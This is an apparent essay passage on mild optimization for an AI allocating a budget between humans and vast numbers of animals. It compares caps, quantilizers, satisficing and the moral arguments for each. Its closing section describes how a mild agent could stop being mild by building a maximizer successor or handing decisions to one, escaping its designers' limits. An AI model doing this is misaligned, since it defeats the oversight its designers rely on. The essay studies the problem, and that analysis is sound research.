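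This cap protects humans only if each animal has a high moral weight. If an animal's weight is a tenth of the figure in the example, spending the whole budget on the animals produces exactly 10,000 units, and the maximizer chooses x = 1. To guarantee humans 90 percent of the budget at every weight, the designer would have to lower the cap to 100 units. At the original weight, the animals would then get only 0.1 percent of the budget.

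The forum post *Moral Weight Doesn't Accrue Linearly* proposes an even lower cap, under which all chickens together, however many there are, count for about a third of one human. Rethink Priorities' median estimate gives a single chicken roughly that much capacity for welfare. In the running example, where each human can gain one unit, an agent under a cap of a third of a unit would help about 3,300 animals and then stop.

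Lohmar argues that caps this low are unfair. Under such a cap, no number of animals could outweigh one human life. Lohmar compares this to saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people, which would be unfair even if the disabled people had less welfare to lose. A cap of 10,000 units avoids this objection, because enough animals can still outweigh a human.

In a diminishing total, each further unit of welfare counts for less than the one before, with no sudden cut-off. The survey article *Population Ethics* describes a related family, variable value theories, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. If the animals' welfare is A = 100,000x, one diminishing total is 10,000(1 − e^(−A/10,000)), which approaches 10,000 without reaching it. Another is 500 ln(1 + A/500), which grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. At the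 best split, moving a little more money to the animals gains exactly as much as it takes from humans.

| Limit in the objective | Animals' share if the budget could help 1 billion | Animals' share if it could help 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight ceiling of 0.00001 | 100% | 100% |
| Class cap of 10,000 units | 10% | 1% |
| Total that levels off at 10,000 units | 46% | 6.9% |
| Logarithmic total | 49.5% | 49.95% |

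A commenter on Forethought's newsletter notes that a logarithm only postpones the repugnant conclusion, because a large enough number can still outweigh the other side. With the logarithm in the table, about 3,200 units of animal welfare outweigh 1,000 units of human welfare. It takes about 240 billion to outweigh 10,000, but the logarithm has no upper limit to prevent this.

### What the total includes

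Class caps and diminishing totals make the value of helping one animal depend on how many others there are. *Moral Weight Doesn't Accrue Linearly* defends this by pointing out that losing the last thousand members of a species seems worse than losing a thousand out of a million. A commenter replies that people value the species itself, just as they regret the loss of a language, and might find a use for it later. The same commenter finds it very counterintuitive that an elephant's suffering should matter less because more elephants live elsewhere. Another commenter asks whether saving the last thousand elephants on Earth should be worth less if a million live on a planet nobody can reach.

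If the welfare total includes all wild insects, their welfare may exceed any cap before the agent acts, and helping more of them would then be worth nothing.

A diminishing total has a subtler version of the problem. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many theories that don't simply add up welfare give nearly the same verdicts as theories that do, provided the choice leaves a large enough population unaffected. They argue that this background population, which includes past people and animals, is far larger than the present human population.

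In the running example, a large background would turn a logarithmic total into a nearly fixed discount on the animals' welfare, so the maximizer would no longer choose the moderate split. It would again choose x = 1 if the discount cut the animals' 100,000 units to 2,000, and x = 0 if the discount cut them to 500.

The designer can avoid this by capping only the difference the agent makes. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* warns that such rules can rank one option above a second that is at least as likely to reach any given level of overall goodness and more likely to reach some levels.

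The effect of a cap on each agent's contribution also depends on how many agents there are. Suppose ten agents each control a tenth of the budget and have a cap of 10,000 units. Each can help 100 humans or produce exactly 10,000 units for animals, so every agent spends its whole share on animals. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the agents share one cap.

A cap would seem less arbitrary if it followed from a theory of value. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes such a theory based on variety. It starts from an argument that standard theories favour endless copies of one life:

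1. Imagine a world of many different people with excellent lives.
2. Raise everyone's welfare to the level of the best-off person. This is an improvement, because nobody is worse off.
3. Replace everyone with copies of the best-off person. If only welfare levels matter, this world is just as good.

The world of copies is therefore better than the varied world, which MacAskill finds hard to believe. On his view, similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate, while experiences unlike any others count almost in full. In the extreme allocation, this would give an agent a reason to stop multiplying ants and support other creatures, including humans. But he treats value as almost linear until there are many very similar experiences, so the agent could still give the ants a great deal first. He also says he designed parts of the theory to avoid unwelcome conclusions, rather than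 deriving them from an independent idea of similarity.

### Four cases

The table compares a maximizer that has a class cap of 10,000 units with a quantilizer that has q = 0.01 and no cap.

| Case | Maximizer with the cap | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many animals | Cuts their share from 10% to 1% | Keeps their share at 5.5% |
| A nearly free action helps a trillion animals | Gains nothing from it once the cap is full | Takes it up to 100 times as often as people do |
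| Further harm to animals beyond a symmetric cap | Loses nothing | Ranks the plan lower |
| Animals' weight is a thousand times too high | Still gives them 10% | Still gives them 5.5% |

If the same money helps ten times as many animals, the maximizer reaches its cap of 100 million animals with a tenth of the spending and puts the savings toward humans. The quantilizer keeps spending the same share on animals, so the number it helps rises from 55 million to 550 million. Neither agent spends a larger share on animals in response to the better opportunity, and the maximizer spends a smaller one.

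Suppose an action would help a trillion animals by one unit each but leave one person without help. Without a cap, the objective values this at 100 million units. If the maximizer has already filled its cap, it rejects the action because it would lose one unit and gain none. If it learns of the action before dividing the budget, it uses the action to fill the cap and gives the animals no other help. It then counts only one ten-thousandth of the benefit.

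Whether the quantilizer takes the action depends on how often ordinary plans include it. Any plan that includes the action outranks every plan that doesn't, so the quantilizer always takes it if at least one in a hundred reference plans do. If only one in ten thousand do, the quantilizer takes it 1 percent of the time, and if none do, the quantilizer never takes it.

A symmetric cap limits how much both harms and benefits to animals can count. Suppose the animals' total can't fall below −10,000 units. If a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, a farm with 100,000 hens, like those described earlier, does 5,000 units of harm, so 200,000 hens reach the limit. A farm with 200 million hens would score no worse than one with 200,000, and the maximizer would build it even if humans gained only a single unit.

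The limit also encourages reckless gambles. Once the total is at the limit of −10,000, an agent would accept a fifty-fifty chance of making the harm a thousand times worse or removing it entirely. The worse outcome still counts as −10,000, so the gamble's expected score is −5,000, which looks like an improvement. Forethought concludes from cases like these that any meaningful lower limit on value is implausible. MacAskill treats good and bad experiences symmetrically by default and admits that his view has hard-to-accept implications in very bad worlds.

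If the designer removes only the lower limit, the objective counts suffering in full and caps only pleasure. The value of relieving insect suffering then has no limit, so a maximizer that can relieve enough of it will again give the animals everything. The designer could instead count in full only the harm that the agent itself adds, and put relief under the cap. That restores the 10 percent split but treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it, which an impartial total was meant to avoid.

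Finally, suppose an animal's true weight is a thousand times lower than the objective assumes. Errors this large are possible. lukeprog, a writer on LessWrong, thinks that animals could have a much higher or much lower moral weight than humans, if they matter at all. Spending the whole budget on the animals would then produce only 100 units, so the humans should get everything. The true total is 1,000 − 900x:

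| Rule | Share to animals | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0% | 1,000 |
| Ordinary behaviour | 1% | 991 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 5.5% | 950 |
| Maximizer with a class cap | 10% | 910 |
| Maximizer without a cap | 100% | 100 |

The cap and the quantilizer prevent most of the damage, but both agents still move money in the wrong direction because the objective still ranks animals first.

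### Whether extreme allocations need hard search

The case for limiting optimization pressure, instead of capping what animals count for, rests on four premises:

1. An agent reaches extreme allocations only by searching hard.
2. Ordinary behaviour rarely contains them.
3. A designer can set how hard the agent optimizes.
4. The agent keeps that setting.

If all four premises are true, a mild optimizer avoids the extreme allocation without anyone having to cap animals' moral weight. Existing budgets support the second premise for insects, though this depends on whose budgets the designer includes. The last two premises depend on what the agent does when it can change itself and when it faces competitors.

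The first premise fits the usual examples of edge instantiation, such as the molecular smiley faces. An agent would have to discover that tiny smiles count, design them and work out how to make them in enormous numbers. A system that considered only a few familiar plans would not find such a plan.

The plan "give everything to the largest group" is much easier to find. An agent in the running example that compares only two plans, everything for humans and everything for animals, picks x = 1 at once. An agent that starts at 1 percent and moves one percentage point at a time whenever that raises the total reaches x = 1 in 99 steps. It never gets stuck, because each step adds 990 units.

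Even a quantilizer can easily choose the extreme if its reference distribution doesn't come from people. Suppose every whole percentage from 0 to 100 is equally likely under the reference distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses x = 1 about 99 percent of the time. With the original reference distribution and the same q, the animals' average share is 5.5 percent.

A defender of the first premise can reply that the plan is easy to state but hard to carry out. This is convincing for an agent that runs a whole economy, which would have to learn how to give insects good lives, keep vast numbers of them alive and deal with the people who objected. It is less convincing for an agent that divides a charitable budget, because that agent may only have to make a payment. It also takes less skill to stop helping humans than to make insects happy, so a system that searched too little could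 harm the humans without doing the animals much good.

Hard search doesn't guarantee an extreme allocation either. A maximizer with a class cap of 10,000 units can examine every possible split and still choose a 10 percent allocation.

The first premise is therefore false for simple allocation problems. Considering fewer plans doesn't make an agent safe if "everything to the animals" is among the first it would consider. A quantilizer avoids this plan because people almost never choose it, which is the second premise. The argument can do without the first premise, but it then supports only methods that tie the agent to ordinary behaviour, not satisficing or a limit on computing time.

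### Whether insects can matter moderately

Some people who take insects very seriously argue that any moderate position is incoherent. On their view, insects can matter enormously or not at all, but not moderately. They compare this to C. S. Lewis's remark that Christianity can be infinitely important or of no importance, but never moderately important. The argument has three steps:

1. There are so many insects that even a tiny weight makes their total enormous. If 600 billion die each second, and each death is one six-millionth as bad as a human's, the total is equivalent to 100,000 human deaths a second. About two people actually die each second.
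2. Their total would be moderate only if the weight happened to fall in the narrow range that cancels out these numbers.
3. How bad a death is for one insect doesn't depend on how many others are dying. We therefore have no reason to expect the weight to fall in that range, and choosing it to get a moderate total would be cheating.

The number of deaths is uncertain, but even a twentieth of it would be equivalent to 5,000 human deaths a second. The third step is a direct argument against class caps, because they make the value of helping one insect depend on how many others there are.

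The argument favours having far fewer insects if most of their lives are miserable, and far more if most are good. People who care about insects still dispute which is true. An AI that accepted the argument could try to empty the world of insects or fill it with them, depending on which it believed.

One reply is that insects hardly matter. Econlib's *Reply to Huemer* (2016) argues that the pain of a creature as unintelligent as a bug is "extremely morally unimportant". On this view, babies' pain still matters because they will normally develop human intelligence. Opponents answer that pain is bad because of how it feels, whoever feels it. With 5 × 10^17 insects, each would also have to count for less than about one sixty-millionth of a human for all of them together to count for less than humanity.

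Another reply appeals to moral uncertainty. Someone unsure whether insects matter enormously or not at all might reasonably treat them as moderately important. Critics object that averaging over these views doesn't make insects moderately important. If there is an even chance that insects in total matter 10,000 times as much as humans or not at all, they matter 5,000 times as much on average.

This calculation becomes unreliable once the weight can also be small. Suppose insects are equally likely to matter 10,000 times as much as humans or one ten-thousandth as much. Fixing the value of humans at 1 makes insects worth about 5,000 on average, but fixing the value of insects at 1 makes humans worth about 5,000 on average. Averaging therefore doesn't show which group matters more unless someone first chooses a common scale. Forethought finds that different ways of putting moral views on a common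 scale can reverse which of two options is better.

A designer can avoid averaging across moral views by dividing the budget among them in proportion to credence, like seats in a parliament. If the designer has 10 percent credence in the view that insects matter enormously, insects would get 10 percent of the budget. Unlike a class cap, this rule doesn't give insects less when helping them becomes cheaper, but the designer still has to decide how much credence each view deserves.

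With mild optimization, a designer can accept that insects matter enormously and still build an agent that gives them a moderate share. A quantilizer doesn't need a weight in the narrow range, because it uses weights only to rank plans. But the charge of status quo bias applies here too, and an advocate for insects can fairly call its 5.5 percent as arbitrary as a convenient weight.

### Using both methods

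In the running example, adding a class cap of 10,000 units to the quantilizer with q = 0.01 changes nothing. The best 1 percent of reference plans are still those that give the animals more than about 4.5 percent, so their average share stays at 5.5 percent. The cap matters only if q is very small. As q approaches zero, the animals' share approaches 10 percent with the cap and 100 percent without it.

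The cap fails in the cases where quantilization alone is least effective. Suppose again that one reference plan in a thousand gives the animals everything. Such a plan scores 10,000 under the cap, which is less than the best score of 10,900 but far more than the 1,990 of an ordinary plan that gives the animals 1 percent. It therefore stays in the best 1 percent, and the quantilizer still chooses such a plan one time in ten.

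To push that plan to the bottom of the ranking, the designer would need a cap below the 1,000 units that humans can gain. With a cap of 500, the quantilizer never gives the animals everything, but it gives them only about 0.5 percent of the budget, half of what they get from ordinary behaviour.

The combination can also have the cap's faults. With ten times as many animals and a cap of 10,000 units, the average share the quantilizer gives them falls from 5.5 percent to about 1 percent.

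A class cap has a much larger effect on an agent with a KL penalty, because that agent responds to the size of scores. With β = 0.01, the agent gives the animals 90 percent of the budget without the cap and about 11 percent with it. If one reference plan in a thousand is extreme, the cap reduces the agent's chance of choosing such a plan from near certainty to about 0.4 percent.

For a quantilizer, a floor for humans works better than a cap on animals. The designer could exclude every plan that leaves humans with less than half of the 1,000 units they could have. This removes the extreme plans from the reference distribution but leaves the animals' average share at 5.5 percent. The floor requires a judgment about what humans are owed, but not about how much insects can count. Its exact level hardly matters, because almost none of the remaining plans come near it. A maximizer with the same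 floor would choose x = 0.5, so any change in the floor would change the outcome by the same amount.

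## What a mild optimizer gives up, and whether that is defensible

If the impartial objective is right, any limit that keeps the agent away from x = 1 makes the outcome worse. A designer who wants such a limit should know how large the loss is and who bears it. The calculations from the running example are again illustrative.

### Who bears the loss

| Rule | Animals helped | Humans helped | Total W | Shortfall from the maximum |
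|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 10 million | 990 | 1,990 | 98,010 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 55 million | 945 | 6,445 | 93,555 |
| Maximizer with a class cap of 10,000 units | 100 million | 900 | 10,900 | 89,100 |
| Maximizer without a cap | 1 billion | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |

The quantilizer's total is more than three times that of ordinary behaviour, but it closes only 4.5 percent of the gap between ordinary behaviour and the maximum, compared with 9 percent for the class cap.

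The animals bear the whole loss. The quantilizer leaves 945 million of them without the help a maximizer would have given, and in exchange 945 humans keep their help. By the objective's measure, the animals lose 94,500 units and the humans gain 945. The people who set the limit are among the group that gains, so they have a motive to find the arguments for the limit convincing.

A designer who is certain that the objective is right has no reason to accept this loss. The case for mildness therefore depends on the possibility that the objective is wrong, but that possibility alone isn't a reason to choose a moderate share.

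### When a moderate share is the best choice

Let p be the designer's credence that the objective is right, meaning how strongly the designer believes it on a scale from 0 to 1. Measure value so that giving the animals the whole budget gains 1 if the objective is right, and a share x gains x. If the objective is wrong, a share x does Kx of harm. The expected value is then:

px − (1 − p)Kx = [p − (1 − p)K]x

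The expression in brackets doesn't depend on x, so the best share is always 0 or 1. With p = 0.5 and K = 5, the bracket equals −2 and the animals should get nothing. With K = 0.5, it equals 0.25 and they should get everything. Increasing the possible harm can only switch the best share from 1 to 0.

In the running example, the designer might fear that the animals feel nothing. Giving them a share x of the budget would then lose 1,000x units of human welfare, compared with a net gain of 99,000x if the objective is right. K is therefore about 0.01, and giving the animals everything has the higher expected value as long as p is above 1 percent, so even a designer who is 98 percent sure that insects feel nothing would give them the whole budget.

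A moderate share becomes best if the harm grows faster than the share does. If the harm is Kx², the expected value is px − (1 − p)Kx², which rises at first and then falls. Its slope is p − 2(1 − p)Kx, and setting this to zero gives:

x = p/(2(1 − p)K)

With p = 0.5 and K = 5, the best share is x = 0.10, which gives an expected value of 0.025. The expected value falls to zero at x = 0.20 and to −2 at x = 1.

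| Credence p that the objective is right | Best share if the harm is 5x | Best share if the harm is 5x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

Even with accelerating harm, a confident designer chooses a share at or near the extreme. For a designer with p = 0.5, the quantilizer's 5.5 percent would be the best share if K were about 9. In the running example, a mistaken choice of x = 1 would then do about 900,000 units of harm, whereas the objective counts the humans' loss as 1,000.

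Some harms may accelerate as losses grow. If the agent first cuts the help that people need least, its last cuts take away what keeps them alive. Large losses are also harder to reverse than small ones.

If humanity could survive on a tenth of the budget but not on less, most of the harm would come at once when the animals' share passed 90 percent. The best share would then often be exactly 90 percent, and guaranteeing humans a tenth would achieve this better than mild optimization. If the main wrong is taking away anyone's help at all, most of the harm comes with the first step, and the best share is again 0 or 100 percent.

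### Maximizing a goal that may be wrong

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has warned that "maximization is perilous" because someone who maximizes one thing gives up everything else for it, which is reckless unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He thinks maximizing is central to the movement's ideas, but its members avoid most of the danger because they often don't maximize in practice.

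The philosopher Toby Ord takes up Karnofsky's phrase in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*. He explains the danger by imagining that we rank all the ways to improve some measure by how much they achieve for their cost, and take the best first. The options left at the end improve the measure only slightly, and some badly damage things we weren't measuring.

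The interview's summary gives Ord's example of a professional swimmer, who at first becomes faster and healthier through better training and diet, and still has time for family and friends. Going from 80 to 100 percent effort then means neglecting relationships, risking injury and perhaps taking steroids for a tiny gain in speed. That is worth it if only speed matters, but disastrous if other things matter too.

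The argument is that the gains shrink towards the end while the losses to everything else grow. The first claim is false for a linear objective. In the running example, raising the animals' share of the budget from 80 to 100 percent increases W from 80,200 to 100,000. The last fifth of the budget therefore adds 19,800 units, exactly as much as the first fifth.

The claim becomes partly true when returns diminish. If benefits grow with the square root of the money spent, 80 percent of the budget achieves about 90 percent of the highest possible total. But a mild optimizer stops much earlier than the swimmer, and 5.5 percent of the budget achieves only about a quarter of that total. Even if returns diminish so steeply that the first fifth of the money does four fifths of the good, 5.5 percent of the budget achieves only about two thirds of what the whole budget would.

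The second claim could still hold even if the first fails. Each further cut could harm humans more than the last, even if the animals keep gaining at a constant rate. Such accelerating harm makes a moderate share best, so the swimmer argument can still support moderation in the running example, but only because of the harm to humans.

Ord's advice is also much less mild than quantilization. He suggests aiming to do most of the good we can, instead of the most good. To reach half of the maximum in the running example, the agent would have to give the animals 49.5 percent of the budget. Ord asks us to compare saving one life, 99 lives or 100 lives, and points out that the important thing is to avoid saving only one. If the maximum in the running example is scaled to 100 lives, ordinary behaviour saves about 2, the quantilizer 6 and the capped maximizer 11.

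Defenders of maximizing respond that the word has two meanings. One is following a single model of what is good to its extreme, which they agree is dangerous. The other is never treating the job as finished, so that someone who has saved a hundred lives still has just as much reason to save another. A designer could accept this second idea and still use a quantilizer, because a plan that helps more animals always ranks higher. A class cap conflicts with the idea, because helping one more animal adds nothing once the cap is reached.

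They also argue that opportunities to do good vary enormously, so a person who settles for a very good one may miss most of the value. In the running example, money spent on animals does a hundred times as much good as money spent on humans, so someone content with a good human charity would never have looked for the better option. Critics reply that a long search for the best option has drawbacks, and that people can improve the world a great deal before they know exactly what to aim for.

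Ord also sees a risk in caution. Moral theories that clash with common opinion are less likely to reflect the prejudices of their time, which gives them what he calls "reformative power". They can draw attention to a group whose suffering almost everyone ignores. But they can also recommend things that are wrong, and he would never follow utilitarianism where it seems most wrong. A conclusion about insects could seem wrong because it is wrong, or because people have always ignored insects.

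Even someone who is certain that only total welfare matters may have a reason to stop short of the maximum, because doing so can be part of what Ord calls moral trade. In a moral trade, each person gives up something they care about less for something they care about more. For example, one person might become vegetarian again for the sake of a friend who cares about factory farming, and the friend might donate to a poverty charity in return.

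In the running example, leaving the humans a tenth of the budget lowers the total from 100,000 to 90,100. If this concession persuades people to increase the whole budget by 11 percent, the total returns to about 100,000. The quantilizer's split, which leaves the humans 94.5 percent, would reach that total only if it made the budget about 15 times as large. Moral trade can therefore justify a modest concession to people who disagree, but hardly one as large as the quantilizer's.

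### A temporary loss and a permanent one

The loss looks much larger over the long run. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than 10^13 potential lives for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

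Bostrom concludes from this that avoiding disaster matters more than reaching the best allocation quickly, because a disaster could prevent those lives from ever existing. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our choices could delay settlement by years or decades. For a utilitarian, reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

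The same reasoning applies to mild optimization. Suppose an agent divides a new budget every year for a billion years, and a certain kind of mistake would destroy all value from then on. Using the quantilizer instead of the maximizer gives up 93,555 units a year. Reducing the chance of the mistake by one percentage point is worth about 10^12 units, which is 1 percent of everything the maximizer could achieve and equals what the quantilizer gives up over almost 11 million years.

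If the agent stays mild for the whole billion years, it gives up about 94 percent of the value it could have produced. By the objective's measure, this is as bad as a 94 percent chance of losing the whole future. Someone who accepts the objective can therefore defend mildness as a temporary measure while people find out whether the objective is right, but not as a permanent way to run the world. People must also use the time to learn something for this defence to work, because a century of mildness without any progress on what insects feel would lose more than nine million units and would not reduce the risk.

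Bostrom's conclusion assumes that each life counts fully, however many others there are, and that the future is not discounted. He thinks it holds even if these assumptions apply to only a significant part of what matters. The conclusion is weaker on person-affecting views, which say that our obligations are mainly to beings who exist now or who will exist whatever we do. On these views, he argues, speed matters as well as safety, because people alive today may die before they can benefit. Most insects live for less than a year, so hardly any of those alive now would survive even a short delay to benefit.

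His argument also gives no reason to favour humans over other kinds of minds. He counts human lives, but maximizing welfare impartially would mean giving a star's energy to whatever kind of mind turns it into the most welfare. A designer who wants to protect humanity because its future is so valuable has to explain why ants or digital minds couldn't have an equally valuable future.

### How much of the best future a near-miss captures

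A future that loses 94 percent of the possible value may feel better to the people living in it than that figure suggests. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines how much of the possible value we would get from futures that seem excellent. It calls a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, defined as one that goes better than 99.99 percent of those we could expect.

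One of its examples is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives and animals hardly suffer. If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilization uses well, this future achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

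Researchers at Forethought think that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, just as a few people are far richer than the rest and a few scientists are cited far more. If so, scale isn't enough either, because a civilization that used every galaxy for something merely good would still lose most of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a society would probably reach a mostly great future only if it aimed for one. A quantilizer can't aim for one unless people already do so fairly often.

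They also offer a model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, while one that is better than 99.9 percent of futures has a value of about 0.48. On these assumptions, only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half that higher value. A single serious failure is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future, just as severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going well.

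*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's factors can't fall below zero, so it leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. This matters for an agent that breeds insects. If the insects' lives were as bad as the objective assumed they were good, the maximizer would produce −100,000 units and the quantilizer about −4,600. Because the sum is linear, the maximizer still has the higher expected total unless the chance that their lives are this bad is above 49.5 percent.

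A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future is barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value. Our own world with all its pain removed might have only a tiny fraction too. In the running example, the quantilizer still helps 55 million animals and 945 people.

Forethought explains what the fractions mean by comparing gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 percent chance of the first and a 50 percent chance of extinction is preferable to the second for certain. In the running example, someone who accepts the sum must prefer a 7 percent chance of the maximizer's outcome, with no welfare at all otherwise, to the quantilizer's outcome for certain, because the gamble has an expected total of 7,000 units, compared with 6,445.

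Many people would refuse this gamble. That could be a reason to reject the linear sum, in which case the size of the loss depends on what replaces it. The table gives each rule's result as a percentage of the best possible result under each of three theories. The first is the linear sum. The second counts the animals' welfare only up to 10,000 units, now as a claim about what is valuable and not just a limit in the agent's objective. The third multiplies the humans' share by the animals' share, so neither can make up for the complete loss of the other.

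| Rule | Sum | Sum with animals' welfare capped | Product of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 6% | 59% | 21% |
| Maximizer with a class cap | 11% | 100% | 36% |
| Maximizer without a cap | 100% | 92% | 0% |

Giving the animals everything is a disaster only under the third theory. Under the second, the uncapped maximizer still does better than the quantilizer, because all the humans together add only 1,000 units to a possible 10,900. So a designer who prefers the quantilizer has to think that losing the humans destroys something no amount of animal welfare can replace, or that it does far more harm than the objective counts. Thinking that the value of insects levels off isn't enough to justify that preference.

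Even under the product theory, the quantilizer achieves only a fifth of the possible value, because the best split is half and half and a mild optimizer tied to ordinary behaviour stays far below that. Its advantage over the uncapped maximizer is that it does moderately badly under all three theories, whereas the maximizer does very well under one and terribly under another.

Forethought adds that theories with an upper limit on value are often just as hard to satisfy. If a theory adds up good and bad things separately and limits only the good, even a small amount of suffering in a very large civilization can cancel most of the value. A designer who holds such a theory would worry most about the suffering that an agent leaves in place, and a quantilizer would probably leave much of it.

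### Satisficing as a moral view

So far the case for mildness has rested on doubt about the objective. Some philosophers have argued for the stronger claim that doing less than the best can be right even if we know what is best. Satisficing consequentialism holds that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. Michael Slote defended the idea in 1984 and hoped it would fit common-sense morality better than maximizing does.

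Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, distinguishes Slote's satisficing from Herbert Simon's. Simon's satisficer still aims for the best result once the effort of searching is included. Slote makes the more radical claim that it can be rational to choose a worse option without any further reason for doing so.

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of the view and argues that all of them permit people to prevent a better outcome in order to bring about a worse one. If 5,000 units are good enough in the running example, an agent could spend 5 percent of the budget on the animals, which produces exactly 5,000 units, and burn the rest. According to the theory, the agent would have done nothing wrong, even though burning the money benefits nobody and leaves 950 people without help it could have bought.

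A quantilizer usually avoids such waste. Burning the money scores badly and people almost never do it, so it would rarely be among the best 1 percent of ordinary plans. But satisficing, as a moral theory, has to explain why the waste would be wrong, and a threshold alone can't do that.

Chappell repairs the view by limiting how much morality can ask of a person instead of setting a level of good results. People must do as much good as they can with a reasonable amount of effort. If they choose to make a greater effort, they must do as much good as that effort allows. Imagine that someone has four options and that morality can ask for at most 10 units of effort:

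| Option | Effort | Lives saved | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | No, because B is within the limit and saves more |
| B | 8 | 50 | Yes |
| C | 30 | 90 | No, because D takes the same effort and saves more |
| D | 30 | 100 | Yes, and more than morality requires |

On Chappell's view, people may do less than the best only to spare themselves an unreasonable burden, so they may never needlessly pass up a chance to do good. The burden that counts is the willpower required, not the loss of money or welfare. Chappell compares a person who has to decide to donate much of their savings with one who set up the same donation while sleepwalking and only has to leave it in place. Both lose the same amount, but the second needs less willpower, so it is easier to justify requiring the donation of them.

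The limit on effort also depends on the situation. According to Chappell, it is never acceptable to do only a little good when slightly more effort would do an enormous amount. In *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, Slater reviews why most philosophers rejected earlier versions of satisficing and is not persuaded by Chappell's revision.

The repaired view offers little support for a mild AI, whatever its merits for people. Giving the animals 100 percent of the budget takes an AI no more willpower than giving them 5 percent, so the limit on effort never applies and the AI must maximize. The humans who lose their help are badly harmed, but Chappell holds that a moral theory is too demanding only when it asks people to do something hard, which is different from something bad happening to them.

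Chappell's theory may still permit the people who decide whether to build such an AI to refuse, because handing over everything they have to insects would take extraordinary willpower. But that permission concerns whether we can blame them, not which allocation is best. The draft paper *Deontic Pluralism* (2019) argues that maximizing, satisficing and purely comparative versions of consequentialism don't really conflict, and that maximizing is correct about what we have most reason to do. A designer who asks what an AI should bring about is asking which allocation is best, so permission to do less doesn't help.

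A utilitarian has a better way to defend mildness. Ord points out that utilitarianism is a standard for judging actions, and that trying to follow it directly may not be the best way to meet that standard. A person who spends breakfast working out which cereal would bring the most happiness will probably end up less happy. Similarly, someone who wants the highest total welfare could build a quantilizer because maximizing a flawed objective would produce less welfare.

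This defence depends on how likely the flaw is and how much harm it would do. If there is a 1 percent chance that x = 1 destroys something the objective leaves out, and the quantilizer would cause none of that harm, the quantilizer has the higher expected value only if what is lost is worth more than about 9.4 million units. That is over nine thousand times the humans' loss as measured by the objective. Someone who thinks humanity's whole future is at stake could easily believe the harm would be that large, but someone dividing a single charitable budget probably couldn't.

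## Whether a mild optimizer stays mild by its own choices

A mild optimizer can allow time for moral research only if it stays mild. An agent that can rewrite its code, build successors or hand work to other systems may stop being mild without any malfunction, if its own decision rule favours the change.

A way of deciding is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it keeps using it even when free to change itself or build successors. Reflective consistency is weaker, requiring only that the agent find its own way of deciding acceptable. The agent may find others acceptable too, like someone who is content in her job but would also take any other on offer.

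### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

Satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the agent in the running example accepts any plan with an expected gain of at least 5,000 units for the animals. It could spend 5 percent of the budget on them itself, build another satisficer with the same threshold, or build a maximizer that gives them 100,000 units. All three plans meet the threshold. Even if building the maximizer used up nine tenths of the budget, the remaining tenth would still produce 10,000 units.

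If the agent picks one of these plans at random every year, the chance that no maximizer has taken over after ten years is less than 2 percent. The change also goes only one way, because a maximizer would lower its expected score by building a satisficer.

Limiting the agent's effort doesn't solve this, since building a maximizer may be the easiest way to get something done. The agent could also start maximizing without building a separate system, because at many points in its reasoning, taking the best option is as easy as taking a good one at random.

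A designer could try to forbid the agent from building maximizers, but would have to define what counts as one. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and search programs, trading software and profit-seeking companies fall somewhere between thermostats and maximizers. Ideally, the limit on the agent would also cover optimization by anything it sets in motion, while still allowing it to build something as mild as itself. That would require a way to measure optimization in all these systems.

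### Whether a quantilizer keeps quantilizing

MIRI argues that quantilizers may avoid the satisficer's problem. Handing decisions to a maximizer is a good way to reach a threshold, but not necessarily a good way to pick at random from the best part of ordinary behaviour. If handing over decisions is "bizarre" by the standard of the reference distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, however high the expected score. Some researchers therefore see quantilization as a step towards reflectively stable mildness.

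*Embedded Agency* presents a less hopeful view, that quantilizers probably won't "tile", or build successors that work the same way. A quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

These claims are compatible. In the running example, handing the budget to a maximizer has an expected total of 100,000, compared with 6,445 for handing it to another quantilizer with q = 0.01. The objective ranks the maximizer far higher, so the quantilizer's only protection is that people rarely delegate this way. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 hands the budget to a maximizer once in 10,000 decisions if one reference plan in a million does so, and every time if one plan in a hundred does.

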